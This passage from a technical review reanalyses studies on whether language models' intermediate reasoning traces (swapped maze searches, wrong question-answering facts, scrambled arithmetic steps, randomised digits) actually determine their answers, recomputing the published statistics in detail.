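| Half | 61.8% | 56.7% | 42.0% | 81.2% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 30.3% |

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) plots accuracy against the share of swapped traces and describes a U-shaped curve. Accuracy is high when all the traces are correct or all are swapped, and lower when the two are mixed. The paper suggests that a model may benefit from a consistent pattern in its training data, whether or not the pattern means anything.

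That would explain a dip in the middle. In a mixed set, the model has to learn two ways of getting from trace to answer. After a correct trace it can read the route from the search, but after a swapped trace it has to work out the route from the maze itself. It also sees fewer examples of each kind. This second explanation does not depend on a preference for consistency itself. The two explanations would be hard to separate without mixed sets that contain as many examples of each kind as the pure sets do.

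The size of the dip is also uncertain. The scores of 79.9% and 83.3% for the pure sets come from models trained on ten times as many mazes, so they can't be compared fairly with the scores for the mixed sets. The earlier version gives 50.1% and 51.6% for pure sets of 50,000 mazes, which would put the ends of the curve below its middle, but those models had shorter training runs. In the same version, a different shuffle of the traces lowered the swapped model's accuracy from 51.6% to 41.5%, a larger change than any difference between the three mixed sets on Wilson mazes. The U shape is therefore suggestive, but it needs several runs at each point before it can support firm conclusions.

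### Why 81.2% cannot settle statistical independence

The half-swapped model still wrote valid traces before 81.2% of its correct answers on Wilson mazes. This figure doesn't show whether valid traces lead to correct answers, because it leaves out the traces that came before wrong answers.

Validity and correctness would be statistically independent only if the validity rate over all outputs were also 81.2%, the rate among correct answers, and the table above doesn't give the overall rate. At 61.8% accuracy, correct answers with valid traces make up 0.618 × 0.812 = 50.2% of all outputs, correct answers with invalid traces make up 11.6%, and wrong answers make up the other 38.2%. The table shows what would follow from three assumptions about the wrong answers.

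| Wrong answers with valid traces | Accuracy after valid traces | Accuracy after invalid traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 23.3% |
| 81.2% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| 100% | 56.8% | 100% |

All three rows are consistent with the published 81.2%. In the top row, a valid trace guarantees a correct answer. In the middle row, validity and correctness are independent, and in the bottom row, answers are more likely to be correct when the trace is invalid.

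The validator's rules make the top row the most plausible. If a trace counts as valid only when the path matches the search, a wrong path can hardly follow a valid trace, because a legal search that reaches the goal yields a legal path. But then much of the dependence between trace validity and path correctness comes from the definition of validity. Learning about the model would require checking traces against the search rules alone and counting separately how often the path departs from a legal search.

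How the program picks tokens also affects the validity rate, which could be near 50% or near 100% for the same model. If the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the ideal predictor for half-swapped data searches the current maze about half the time. If the program always takes the most probable token, the model will search the current maze almost every time, because the other half of the probability is spread over the start cells of many different mazes.

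### A pretrained model on the same mazes

To test whether the findings extend to a pretrained model, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. They rewrote the search log in English, with one sentence for each cell the search opens or closes, including the cell's costs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

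| Test mazes | Before fine-tuning | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 1.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| DFS | 1.3% | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard | 14.5% | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

The swapped model again wrote no valid traces before its correct answers, and it scored far above the model before fine-tuning. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that their findings also apply to pretrained models.

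The comparison with the no-trace model supports a more limited conclusion, because this model can solve Wilson mazes without the trace, unlike the small network. Valmeekam and colleagues' caveat about prior exposure to mazes also applies, because the model already solved 14.5% of Drunkard mazes before fine-tuning.

The other rows are also evidence against a general claim that the content of a trace doesn't matter. On DFS mazes, correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points over no traces, while swapped traces lowered it slightly. On Drunkard mazes, where swapped traces had helped the small network most, they lowered the pretrained model's accuracy by 23 points compared with no traces.

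### An intervention on the training data

Kambhampati and colleagues call the swapped-trace training a "causal intervention". The term is right for training, since the comparison shows how the choice of training traces affects the model's accuracy.

This experiment doesn't test whether the answers are causally independent of the traces. To test that, an experimenter would have to replace a trained model's trace with a search of another maze, then let the model write a path. The high accuracy of the model trained on swapped traces suggests that the path would often stay the same, because the model evidently reaches correct paths after searches unrelated to the maze. But it was wrong on 16.7% of Wilson mazes, and irrelevant traces could have misled it there. A first check would be whether those wrong paths run through cells explored in the irrelevant traces.

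## Question-answering models trained on wrong intermediate facts

The swapped traces that Valmeekam and colleagues used came from unrelated mazes, so they held no useful information about the maze being solved. In question answering, researchers can build a wrong trace from the same passage as the right one. Such a trace looks more relevant, and it is harder to be sure that it is wrong. Bhambri and colleagues published the main study of this kind in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They conclude that correct traces and correct answers are only weakly related. By their own percentages, this is roughly true on one of their datasets and clearly false on another.

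### A trace with two steps

Each trace names the type of question (the classification step) and then quotes the fact or facts from the passage that answer it (the retrieval step). The wrong traces get both steps wrong. Bhambri and colleagues count a trace as correct only if both steps are right.

They used three datasets:

- CoTemp asks what else a person was doing during some period of their career. It has four question types and 950 test questions, and most answers need one or two facts.
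- MARCO contains real queries to the Bing search engine, with long passages from web pages. It has five types, with 200 test questions each, and one paragraph holds the answer.
- bAbI is a set of artificial comprehension exercises, such as counting or simple deduction. Bhambri and colleagues used 11 of its 20 types and 376 test questions, which need about three facts each.

They fine-tuned two small chat models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Their project page also lists two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but all the figures below are for the two small models.

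### A wrong fact before the right employer

One CoTemp passage lists nine facts about a man called Morus Hasratyan. He worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966, and the question asks who else employed him at that time. The History Museum of Armenia did, from 1964 to 1975. The type is "during", because the university job falls within the museum job. Before fine-tuning, both models answered "Bishop's University", where he worked from 1972 to 1975. The fine-tuned models wrote these traces:

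| Model | Type stated | Fact quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, correct traces | equal | History Museum of Armenia, 1964 to 1975 |
| Llama, correct traces | during | History Museum of Armenia, 1964 to 1975 |
| Qwen, wrong traces | equal | ISCTE – Lisbon University Institute, 1957 to 1960 |
| Llama, wrong traces | overlap | Royal Air Force College Cranwell, February 1959 |

In this example, a wrong fact comes before the right employer, the museum. A model that copied the employer from its trace would have answered with the Lisbon institute or the air force college, so the museum must have come from the passage. The Lisbon institute is not among the nine facts in the printed passage.

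The trace in the top row also counts as incorrect under the study's rules, because the type should be "during", but it quotes the fact that contains the answer. A correct answer after this trace is therefore unsurprising, but one after the trace with the Lisbon institute needs another explanation. The count of "correct answers with incorrect traces" includes both cases.

The no-trace versions of both models also named the museum, so fine-tuning on questions and answers alone was enough for this problem. The wrong trace may have been extra text that the model learned to write before the answer.

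### Answer accuracy on the three datasets

| Dataset and model | Before fine-tuning | No traces | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen | 6.35% | 60.33% | 52.88% | 63.88% |
| CoTemp, Llama | 7.48% | 44.65% | 39.55% | 45.58% |
| MARCO, Qwen | 0% | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama | 1.7% | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen | 0% | 97.9% | 94.41% | 95.21% |
| bAbI, Llama | 12.8% | 96.5% | 94.41% | 86.17% |

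On CoTemp, training on wrong traces gave higher accuracy than training on correct ones, by 11 points for Qwen and 6 for Llama. The CoTemp accuracies appear to be plain averages over the four question types, which gives the 87 "equal" questions as much weight as the 619 "during" questions. Because the smaller types have so few questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points. The lead over correct traces is probably real, at least for Qwen. The lead over training without traces, 3.6 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama, could easily be noise.

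Correct traces lowered accuracy on CoTemp, which is the more puzzling result. Some CoTemp questions have several right answers, and Bhambri and colleagues also report recall (the share of the right names that the model gave) and precision (the share of the names it gave that were right). The correct-trace version of Qwen was 7.2 points lower on recall and 3.1 points lower on precision than the wrong-trace version, so it lost more by leaving names out than by adding false ones. A model that takes its answer from the facts in its trace would show this pattern, because any fact missing from the trace would also be missing from the answer. A model trained on wrong facts can't learn to copy its answer from the trace and has to use the passage, much like a no-trace model. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models, and the pattern is fainter for Llama. If the explanation is right, correct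 traces lowered accuracy because the answers depended on them.

The CoTemp result does not hold on the other datasets. On MARCO, Qwen scored 6.0 points higher when trained on correct traces than on wrong ones, and Llama scored 4.8 points higher. On bAbI, Qwen's results with correct and wrong traces differed by only three questions out of 376, but Llama scored 8 points lower with wrong traces than with correct ones, and 10 points lower than when trained without traces. These results are hard to reconcile with Bhambri and colleagues' claim that the correctness of training traces "does not even matter".

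Two other scores may be misleading. Qwen scored 0% on bAbI before fine-tuning, probably more because of the form of its answers than their content, since the exercises are easy and it scored 97.9% after fine-tuning. The no-trace version of Qwen scored 3.4% on MARCO, while the smaller Llama scored 33.4%. If the 3.4% is accurate, even wrong traces helped Qwen a great deal on MARCO. But I think a formatting problem or a misprint is at least as likely as a real tenfold gap, so I wouldn't rely much on that figure.

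These traces are also very short, roughly 35 to 85 tokens. Bhambri and colleagues got the best accuracy of any trace type they tried when they fine-tuned on the long traces of DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model. The small or negative effect of the two-step traces therefore may not hold for longer ones.

### Right facts from models trained on wrong ones

A model that had fully learned the wrong-trace data would never state the right type or quote the right fact. The trained models were far from this on two of the three datasets. In the table, "correct" and "wrong" refer to the training traces, and the last two columns give the average length of the traces the models wrote.

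| Dataset and model | Type right, correct | Type right, wrong | Fact right, correct | Fact right, wrong | Length, correct | Length, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen | 47.06% | 20.36% | 78.99% | 56.92% | 46 | 34 |
| CoTemp, Llama | 39.09% | 18.8% | 79.4% | 73.62% | 44 | 40 |
| MARCO, Qwen | 60.4% | 6.9% | 40.6% | 52.5% | 68 | 85 |
| MARCO, Llama | 59.9% | 20% | 21.4% | 43.9% | 56 | 80 |
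| bAbI, Qwen | 61.7% | 17.82% | 24.73% | 0% | 43 | 42 |
| bAbI, Llama | 61.7% | 3.46% | 24.73% | 0% | 42 | 39 |

On CoTemp, the models trained on wrong traces named the right type about a fifth of the time, a little below the one in four expected from guessing. They had learned to write a type but not much about which one to avoid. Llama's 20% on MARCO is what a model would score by stating the same type for every question, because the five types are equally common there. Qwen's 6.9% is well below chance, so it had partly learned to identify the right type and write another.

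The retrieval scores are much harder to explain. On CoTemp, models trained only on wrong facts supposedly quoted the right one 57% and 74% of the time. Picking one of Hasratyan's nine facts at random would succeed 11% of the time. On MARCO, the models trained on wrong traces quoted the right paragraph more often than those trained on correct traces, by 12 points for Qwen and more than 22 for Llama. It would be very odd if training a model to quote wrong paragraphs made it better at finding the right ones than training it to quote right ones.

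The scoring rule might account for this, but Bhambri and colleagues don't state one. An exact-match rule would give a wrong fact no credit, but a rule based on shared words could give it a lot, because nearly all the facts in a CoTemp passage have the form "Morus Hasratyan worked for" followed by an employer and dates, and the paragraphs that come with a search query tend to be about the same subject. Longer quotations would also tend to share more words with the right one, which would fit the trace lengths. On MARCO, the four models rank in the same order by trace length as by retrieval score, from Llama with correct traces (length 56, score 21.4%) to Qwen with wrong traces (length 85, score 52.5%). On CoTemp the order is almost the same. Four models per dataset are too few to prove this, and bAbI doesn't show the pattern.

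Another possibility is that some of the "wrong" facts were partly relevant. Bhambri and colleagues print five further examples of wrong traces, and four contain something irrelevant, such as a claim that a Quebec politician was Prime Minister of Albania. The fifth concerns Thomas Wenski, who became auxiliary bishop and titular bishop on the same day in 1997. The question asks what position he held while auxiliary bishop, and the wrong trace gives the date he became auxiliary bishop, 24 June 1997. The date isn't the answer, but a reader needs it to find the answer.

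An easy way to check whether the scoring is at fault is to run the scorer on the wrong training traces. They should score 0%. If they score 60%, the retrieval scores on CoTemp and MARCO are weak evidence of what the models quoted.

Either explanation weakens the claim that these models answer correctly after wrong traces. If the retrieval scores are accurate, most of the CoTemp traces contained the right fact and were wrong only in the stated type, which the answer doesn't need. For Qwen, at least 7% of all answers must still have been correct when the trace lacked the right fact, because answer accuracy (63.88%) exceeds retrieval accuracy (56.92%). Llama's scores don't guarantee any such cases. If the scorer instead marked some incorrect traces as correct, more traces were wrong than the scores indicate, but every count that depends on trace correctness is also wrong.

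The bAbI results are clearer. Neither model trained on wrong traces ever quoted the right facts, yet they answered 95.21% and 86.17% of the questions correctly. A scorer that requires all three facts could miss partly correct quotations, and the low score of 24.73% for correct traces suggests that it was strict. The results are good evidence that correct answers often follow wrong traces, but they don't show that the models needed those traces, since the models without traces answered even more accurately.

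### Rebuilding the confusion matrices

A confusion matrix, like the earlier one for school mathematics, is a two-by-two table that counts outputs by whether the trace and the answer are correct. Bhambri and colleagues call a correct answer after an incorrect trace a "false positive". They stress how common false positives are in the models trained on *correct* traces. For Llama, these make up 25.7% of all outputs on CoTemp, 32.7% on MARCO and 71.54% on bAbI.

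Those shares can't show whether trace and answer are related, but the paper gives enough other percentages to recover the full counts. For Llama on CoTemp, 35.15% of the wrong answers followed a correct trace, and 51.8% of the correct traces led to a wrong answer. With 950 questions, only one set of whole numbers fits all three figures:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 174 | 187 |
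| Incorrect trace | 244 | 345 |

The other rows below come from the same arithmetic, using the published accuracies where needed. Three sets of numbers fit for Qwen on CoTemp, and the table uses the one whose overall accuracy is closest to the published figure.

| Correct-trace model | Share of traces correct | Answers right after a correct trace | Answers right after an incorrect trace | Trace and answer both right, share of all |
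|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Llama | 38.0% | 48.2% | 41.4% | 18.3% |
| CoTemp, Qwen | 48.0% | 57.2% | 50.4% | 27.5% |
| MARCO, Llama | 19.1% | 5.2% | 40.4% | 1.0% |
| MARCO, Qwen | 36.3% | 6.9% | 37.4% | 2.5% |
| bAbI, Llama | 24.2% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 22.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen | 23.7% | 95.5% | 96.9% | 22.6% |

(For Qwen on bAbI, these counts imply 96.5% accuracy, not the published 94.41%. The published accuracy and both step scores are identical to Llama's, so someone may have copied the wrong row.)

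The relationship between trace correctness and answer accuracy varies across the three datasets. On bAbI, a correct trace makes almost no difference to the chance of a correct answer, which is consistent with independence, although nearly all the answers are right anyway. On CoTemp, answers are about 7 points more accurate after a correct trace. On MARCO, they are more than 30 points less accurate after a correct trace, a strong relationship in the unexpected direction.

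I don't know what causes the MARCO result. It could come from the mix of questions, if for some types the right paragraph is easy to identify but the answer is long and a model rarely matches it. It could also come from the retrieval scorer. A breakdown by question type would help separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, it would be wrong to describe trace and answer as unrelated on MARCO.

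The table also helps explain the study's best-known number. The abstract says that correct traces led to correct solutions "only for 28% test-set problems". This figure most likely counts the problems where trace and answer were both right, as a share of *all* test problems, because the only close match in the table is the 27.5% in the last column, for Qwen on CoTemp. On their project page, Bhambri and colleagues shorten the claim to "only 28% of the time", which suggests that 72% of correct traces end in a wrong answer. None of the six models has a rate near 28% in the column for answers after a correct trace.

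The share of problems with both a correct trace and a correct answer is low partly because correct traces were rare. When Qwen wrote a correct trace on CoTemp, its answer was right 57.2% of the time. Llama's results on bAbI show how misleading this share can be. Its trace and answer were both right on only 22.9% of problems, but 94.5% of its correct traces were followed by a correct answer.

### What the chi-squared tests can show

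The formal claim of independence concerns the models trained on wrong traces. The project page says that the two chi-squared values, 0.34 and 2.93, "confirm the null hypothesis", but values below the 3.841 threshold only fail to rule out independence. How strongly they support independence depends on how large a relationship the test could have missed.

The p-value is the probability of a chi-squared value at least as large as the one observed if trace and answer are independent. It is about 0.56 for the value of 0.34 and about 0.09 for 2.93. The second p-value is near the usual 0.05 threshold, so treating it as evidence of independence would be strange.

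For a two-by-two table with $N$ outputs, the size of the correlation between trace correctness and answer correctness follows directly from the statistic:

$$|\varphi| = \sqrt{\chi^2 / N}.$$

Bhambri and colleagues don't name the dataset behind the two values. It can't be bAbI alone, because every wrong-trace output there had the wrong facts, leaving no correct traces to compare. If it was CoTemp ($N = 950$), the correlations are about 0.02 and 0.06, and the 1,000 MARCO questions would give nearly the same figures.

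Those correlations sound negligible, but correlation is a poor guide to the difference in accuracy when one kind of trace is rare. If $v$ is the share of correct traces and $a$ is the overall answer accuracy, then

$$\varphi = \text{gap} \times \sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{a(1-a)}},$$

where the gap is the accuracy after correct traces minus the accuracy after incorrect ones. The wrong-trace models named the right type on only about a fifth of CoTemp questions, and a correct trace needs the right fact as well, so $v$ can't be much above 20% and may be far lower. Suppose it is 10% and half the answers are right. A correlation of 0.06 then corresponds to a gap of about 9 points. Allowing for sampling error, the data would be compatible with anything from no gap to one of about 20 points.

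For the version of Llama trained on correct traces, the counts on CoTemp show a gap of 6.8 points and give a chi-squared value of 4.17, so the same test rejects independence. The test can detect a gap this small because 38% of the model's traces were correct. If only 10% were correct and accuracy were similar, the same gap would give a value of about 1.6, and the test would not reject independence. A study would then need about 4,700 questions, five times as many as CoTemp has, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

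## Mathematics models and how much corruption their answers survive

In the question-answering study, it was hard to be sure which traces were wrong. Computer-generated school arithmetic questions avoid this problem because the program records every quantity and how it depends on the others. Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a generator that Tian Ye and colleagues built to study how language models learn to reason. iGSM also controls how many steps a solution needs, so the experiments can show how long a solution must be before a model can no longer find the answer without a useful trace.

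### The manatee problem

In one iGSM problem, each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the gut), and each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has.

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The correct trace has five steps:

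| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w = 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 39, which becomes 16 |
| Organs per marsh | z = A × m = 336, which becomes 14 |

The walruses are a distraction. The last two quantities don't appear in the four statements, so the solver has to work out that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands.

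The difficulty of a problem is its number of operations, or "op". A quantity with $t$ inputs adds $\max(1, t-1)$ to op, and a constant such as the 3 above counts as an input. The five quantities needed for the answer here each have one or two inputs, so each adds 1 and the problem has op 5. Quantities that the answer doesn't depend on, like the walruses, add nothing.

A trace can be invalid even when every value in it is correct, because the checker described earlier compares the names of the inputs in each step with the ones the problem requires. If a model wrote m = A + w instead of m = Q + w, every number would still be right, because A and Q are both 21. The checker would still reject the step, since the number of manatees in a marsh is not a number of organs.

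### Swapped traces on short and long problems

The models are 12-layer transformers trained on problems with op 15 or less. Puduppully and colleagues tested them on 4,096 new problems with the same range of lengths, and on another 4,096 at each of several fixed lengths. The swapped model answered 81.7% of the mixed-length problems correctly without ever writing a valid trace, and the no-trace model answered 87.6% correctly.

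These averages depend heavily on the mix of problem lengths, because 57% of the problems need five operations or fewer. If every length from op 1 to op 15 counted equally, the averages would be 63.1% and 70.7%. The next table shows accuracy by length.

| Op | Test problems | Correct traces | No traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 419 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 5 | 396 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
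| 7 | 266 | 100.0% | 94.4% | 82.3% |
| 8 | 259 | 100.0% | 84.6% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 194 | 100.0% | 58.2% | 36.6% |
| 12 | 127 | 100.0% | 40.9% | 33.9% |
| 15 | 4,096 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 4,096 | 83.3% | 18.0% | 16.5% |
| 23 | 4,096 | 58.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% |

On short problems, the swapped model almost always answers correctly after an irrelevant trace. Its traces contain quantities from other problems, so the model must be getting the answer from the question.

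Answering 0 could account for most of the swapped model's correct answers on long problems. A product is 0 whenever one of its factors is 0, so zeros spread through the calculations, and 14% to 16% of problems have the answer 0. A program that always printed 0 would therefore score about 15%, well above the 4.3% expected from random guessing. If the swapped model solved some of the op-15 problems and answered 0 to the rest, it would need to solve only about 6% of them to score 19.9%. Puduppully and colleagues don't report how often it answers 0, and its accuracy on problems with other answers would be a better measure of its ability.

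The swapped traces also seem to do some harm. The no-trace model scores higher at every level from op 5 to op 15, by up to 22 points. The swapped model's accuracy at a given level is about the same as the no-trace model's on problems one or two operations longer. A second swapped run scored 79.9% on the mixed set, so the gap is probably real, though there was only one no-trace run.

Giving each problem a borrowed trace with the right number of operations made no difference, and the model answered 81.4% of the mixed set correctly. If the extra tokens had provided useful computation, one might expect longer traces on harder problems to help. But that assumes the model learned to match the length of its trace to the problem, and Puduppully and colleagues don't report whether it did.

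In terms of the four senses of "decoupled", models trained on corrupted traces routinely show co-occurrence on short problems, and their traces are dispensable, since leaving them out improves accuracy. Neither finding applies to the model trained on correct traces, which scores 74 points more than the no-trace model at op 15. A correct trace is therefore far from dispensable on long problems.

### Limits on unwritten calculation

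A transformer calculates in layers, each using the output of the layer below. While processing a token, a layer can also use what lower layers calculated for earlier tokens. But a result from a high layer can't return to a low layer until the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. So the number of layers limits how many steps in a row the model can do without writing down a result.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this argument precise. Their "opaque serial depth" is the length of the longest calculation that a model can do between tokens that people can read. To measure it, they break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs each and find the longest chain. Adding up $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so for a transformer with $L$ layers, a text of $T$ tokens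 and $D$ numbers passed between layers for each token, the depth grows no faster than

$$L(\log T + \log D).$$

Doubling the number of layers doubles this limit, while doubling the length of the text barely changes it.

This explains why correct traces help so much on long problems. Once the model has written A = 21, it can read the 21 back and start the next step from there, so each run of the network has to do only a small part of the work. The swapped model also writes tokens before its answer, but it can't use them this way. In the two printed examples, its sentences about canned peas are nearly the same for different problems, so reading them back gives the network no information about the current one. The extra tokens let it do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of them. Puduppully and colleagues note a similar pattern in earlier work on filler tokens, where filler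 helped on a task whose parts can be done in parallel but did not seem to replace step-by-step traces.

The theory predicts that accuracy will fall at some length, but it doesn't predict that this will happen at around eight operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give upper limits on depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These limits are counted in elementary operations, and a single step of an iGSM solution takes many of them. The true depth could also be much lower than the limit.

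Some chains also need less depth than they appear to. Suppose B is 3 more than A, and C is twice B. A network can merge these steps into C = 2A + 6 before it knows A. By merging neighbouring steps like this, it could handle a chain of eight in three rounds. Steps that multiply two calculated quantities are harder to merge. A trained network may not find such shortcuts, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are often far less efficient than the theoretical optimum.

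General language models seem to manage much shorter chains than these small specialists. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for one person's year. The answer takes two steps, and the models had to give it without writing the first. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, though the transformers among them reached about 50% when no unrelated text came before the question. Without that text, every model scored at least 99.1% when the year was stated directly. The paper argues that the two-step ability emerges late, so longer training may well bring it out. The iGSM models learned to do four operations without writing them down after about 51 million examples of a single task, which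 suggests that the practical limit depends at least as much on training as on the number of layers.

Training could also explain the fall with difficulty. A correct trace gives the network the result of every step, whereas the no-trace model has to learn the whole chain from one final number, which is harder for longer chains even if the network has enough layers to compute them. Long problems are also rare. Only 13 of the 4,096 problems in the mixed test set have op 15, and the training data presumably has a similar mix.

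Two experiments would help separate these explanations. Training the no-trace model for longer, with more long problems, should raise its accuracy if the difficulty is in learning, and adding layers should raise it if the limit is serial depth. It would also help to sort the test problems by their longest chain of dependent steps instead of by op. The two measures are equal in the manatee problem, because each of the five steps needs the one before it, but in other problems some operations can run in parallel.

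Serial depth still matters for models much larger than these. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that a version of the measure closely follows the number of layers across open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. They designed it to ignore ordinary fine-tuning, even when that makes a model's traces illegible. A low depth therefore means that long calculations have to pass through written tokens, but a reader may not understand those tokens.

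### Why the mazes gave a different result

On iGSM, models trained with swapped traces did slightly worse than models trained without traces. But on mazes, the small network of Valmeekam and colleagues scored 83.3% with swapped traces and only 10.0% without traces. Their Sokoban models did better without traces than with swapped ones, and so did their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on every type of maze except one that it could barely solve. The large benefit from irrelevant traces may therefore be specific to small networks learning mazes from scratch.

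Several differences between the tasks could account for this. A maze answer is a long path that one wrong turn can ruin, while an iGSM answer is a single number. A search log gives the network far more tokens to calculate in than a few sentences of arithmetic do. The maze networks also had only 500,000 training problems, so the one trained without traces may have needed more.

The swapped maze models also did well on some unfamiliar mazes, while the swapped iGSM models had almost no accuracy left beyond op 15. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because the unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but the same grid size, whereas harder iGSM problems need more steps in sequence. This explanation fits the serial-depth argument. Sorting the maze results by the length of the correct path would test it directly, by showing whether the swapped models fall behind on longer paths.

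### Traces with a scrambled beginning

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on the shuffled traces introduced earlier, with the first 10% to 100% of sentences scrambled into a single block. Because they scrambled whole sentences, the share of scrambled tokens differs from the share of scrambled sentences.

| Sentences scrambled | Tokens scrambled | Op 15 or less | Op 15 | Op 20 | Op 23 |
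|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% | 21% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% | 29% | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 75% | 61% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| No trace | – | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

None of these models wrote a valid trace, yet the 10% model matched the one trained on correct traces, even on problems longer than any in training. Its small lead at op 20 and op 23 is not meaningful, because two runs with correct traces differed by ten points at op 23. The 30% model scored 50 points higher than the no-trace model at op 15. This result is reliable, since a second run of the 30% model scored 69.4%.

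The traces are always invalid and the answers are mostly right, but this is not strong evidence of decoupling. The scrambled block alone makes a trace fail the check, and the model can still copy its answer from the intact last sentence. In both outputs that Puduppully and colleagues print from the 30% model, the answer matches the value in that sentence, even where the value is wrong.

The comparison with the other models suggests that the 30% model's answers depend on its traces. At op 15, the 30% model scored 74.9%, the swapped model 19.9% and the no-trace model 24.7%. All three fail to write valid traces (the no-trace model writes none at all), but only the 30% model's traces have relevant content. So that content, even partly scrambled, very likely explains the model's higher score on long problems. To confirm this, someone would have to edit the intact sentences and see whether the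 answer changes.

The scrambled block also contains part of the calculation. In the printed output with the correct answer, the block includes the numbers 14 and 13, which are not in the question. They come from two additions modulo 23: 22 + 15 gives 14, and 22 + 14 gives 13. A later sentence then uses the 13. This is a single example, but it shows that a model can write intermediate results in text no reader could follow and then use at least one of them.

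The example also suggests why scrambling 10% of the sentences does no damage. In most problems that affects only one sentence, and at op 20 it affects at most two. Suppose the sentence is "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18". The scrambled block still contains only one letter and one number, so it is clear that w is 18. Scrambling the first two sentences of the manatee trace gives a block with the letters w and A and the numbers 3, 18 and 21, and it is no longer clear which number belongs to which letter. At op 15, the 30% condition can scramble up to five sentences. The printed output with a wrong answer mixes up which number belongs to which letter.

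The lowest scores in the table occur because the 75% and 100% models mostly fail to finish writing on problems beyond the training range, so they never give an answer. This is how they can score below the 15% they would get by always answering 0, and the same problem may affect their results at op 15. These scores therefore provide little evidence about whether the networks could have found the answer.

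On the mixed set, though, the fully scrambled model also does worse than the swapped model (66.6% against 81.7%), even though its training traces contained all the right numbers. One likely reason is that scrambled tokens come in random order, so the final result may come before the values it depends on. In that case the model has to calculate the result without having written those values first, which is much harder than writing an irrelevant trace about canned peas.

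### Randomised digits in a pretrained model

In an earlier and better-known experiment, from February 2025, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 long solutions by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct final answers. They also trained models on versions of the data in which they had replaced some of the digits with random ones, and averaged each model's scores over four sets of competition problems.

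A random digit from 0 to 9 is right one time in ten by chance. With 70% of digits randomised, the chance that a given digit is still correct is therefore

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37.$$

| Digits randomised | Chance that a digit is still right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 66.3% |
| 20% | 82% | 64.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 64.2% |
| 70% | 37% | 62.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 2.7% |

Li and colleagues report an average score of 56.7% for the model before fine-tuning, though the four scores they list average 54.2%. Against either baseline, training on data with 70% of the digits randomised improved the model by more than 5 points. It scored 4.3 points lower than the model trained on clean data, and three problems on the 30-problem AIME 2024 account for 2.5 of those points.

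Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The fall from 62.0% to 2.7% makes that hard to accept as a general claim. At 70% corruption, the right digit is still by far the most likely one in each position, with a 37% chance compared with 7% for each of the nine others. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly and always wrote the most likely digit would write a completely correct solution. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the data no longer contain any information about which is right.

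A model trained on traces with 70% of the digits randomised might well write mostly correct traces itself, but nobody seems to have checked. Li and colleagues report output length and the number of words such as "wait" for the models trained on deleted, replaced or reordered steps, but only accuracy for the digit experiment.

The collapse to 2.7% suggests that Li and colleagues randomised the answers in the digit data too. The model could already solve more than half of these problems before fine-tuning, and it is hard to see why it would lose nearly all of that ability if the training answers had been correct. If it had learned to write random digits in its answers as well, it would probably score near zero.

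If so, a two-digit answer in the 70% data was right only about 14% of the time, because both digits had to survive. In that case, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can tolerate very noisy data. It isn't evidence of decoupling, because that would require knowing that the trained model wrote bad traces and still answered correctly.

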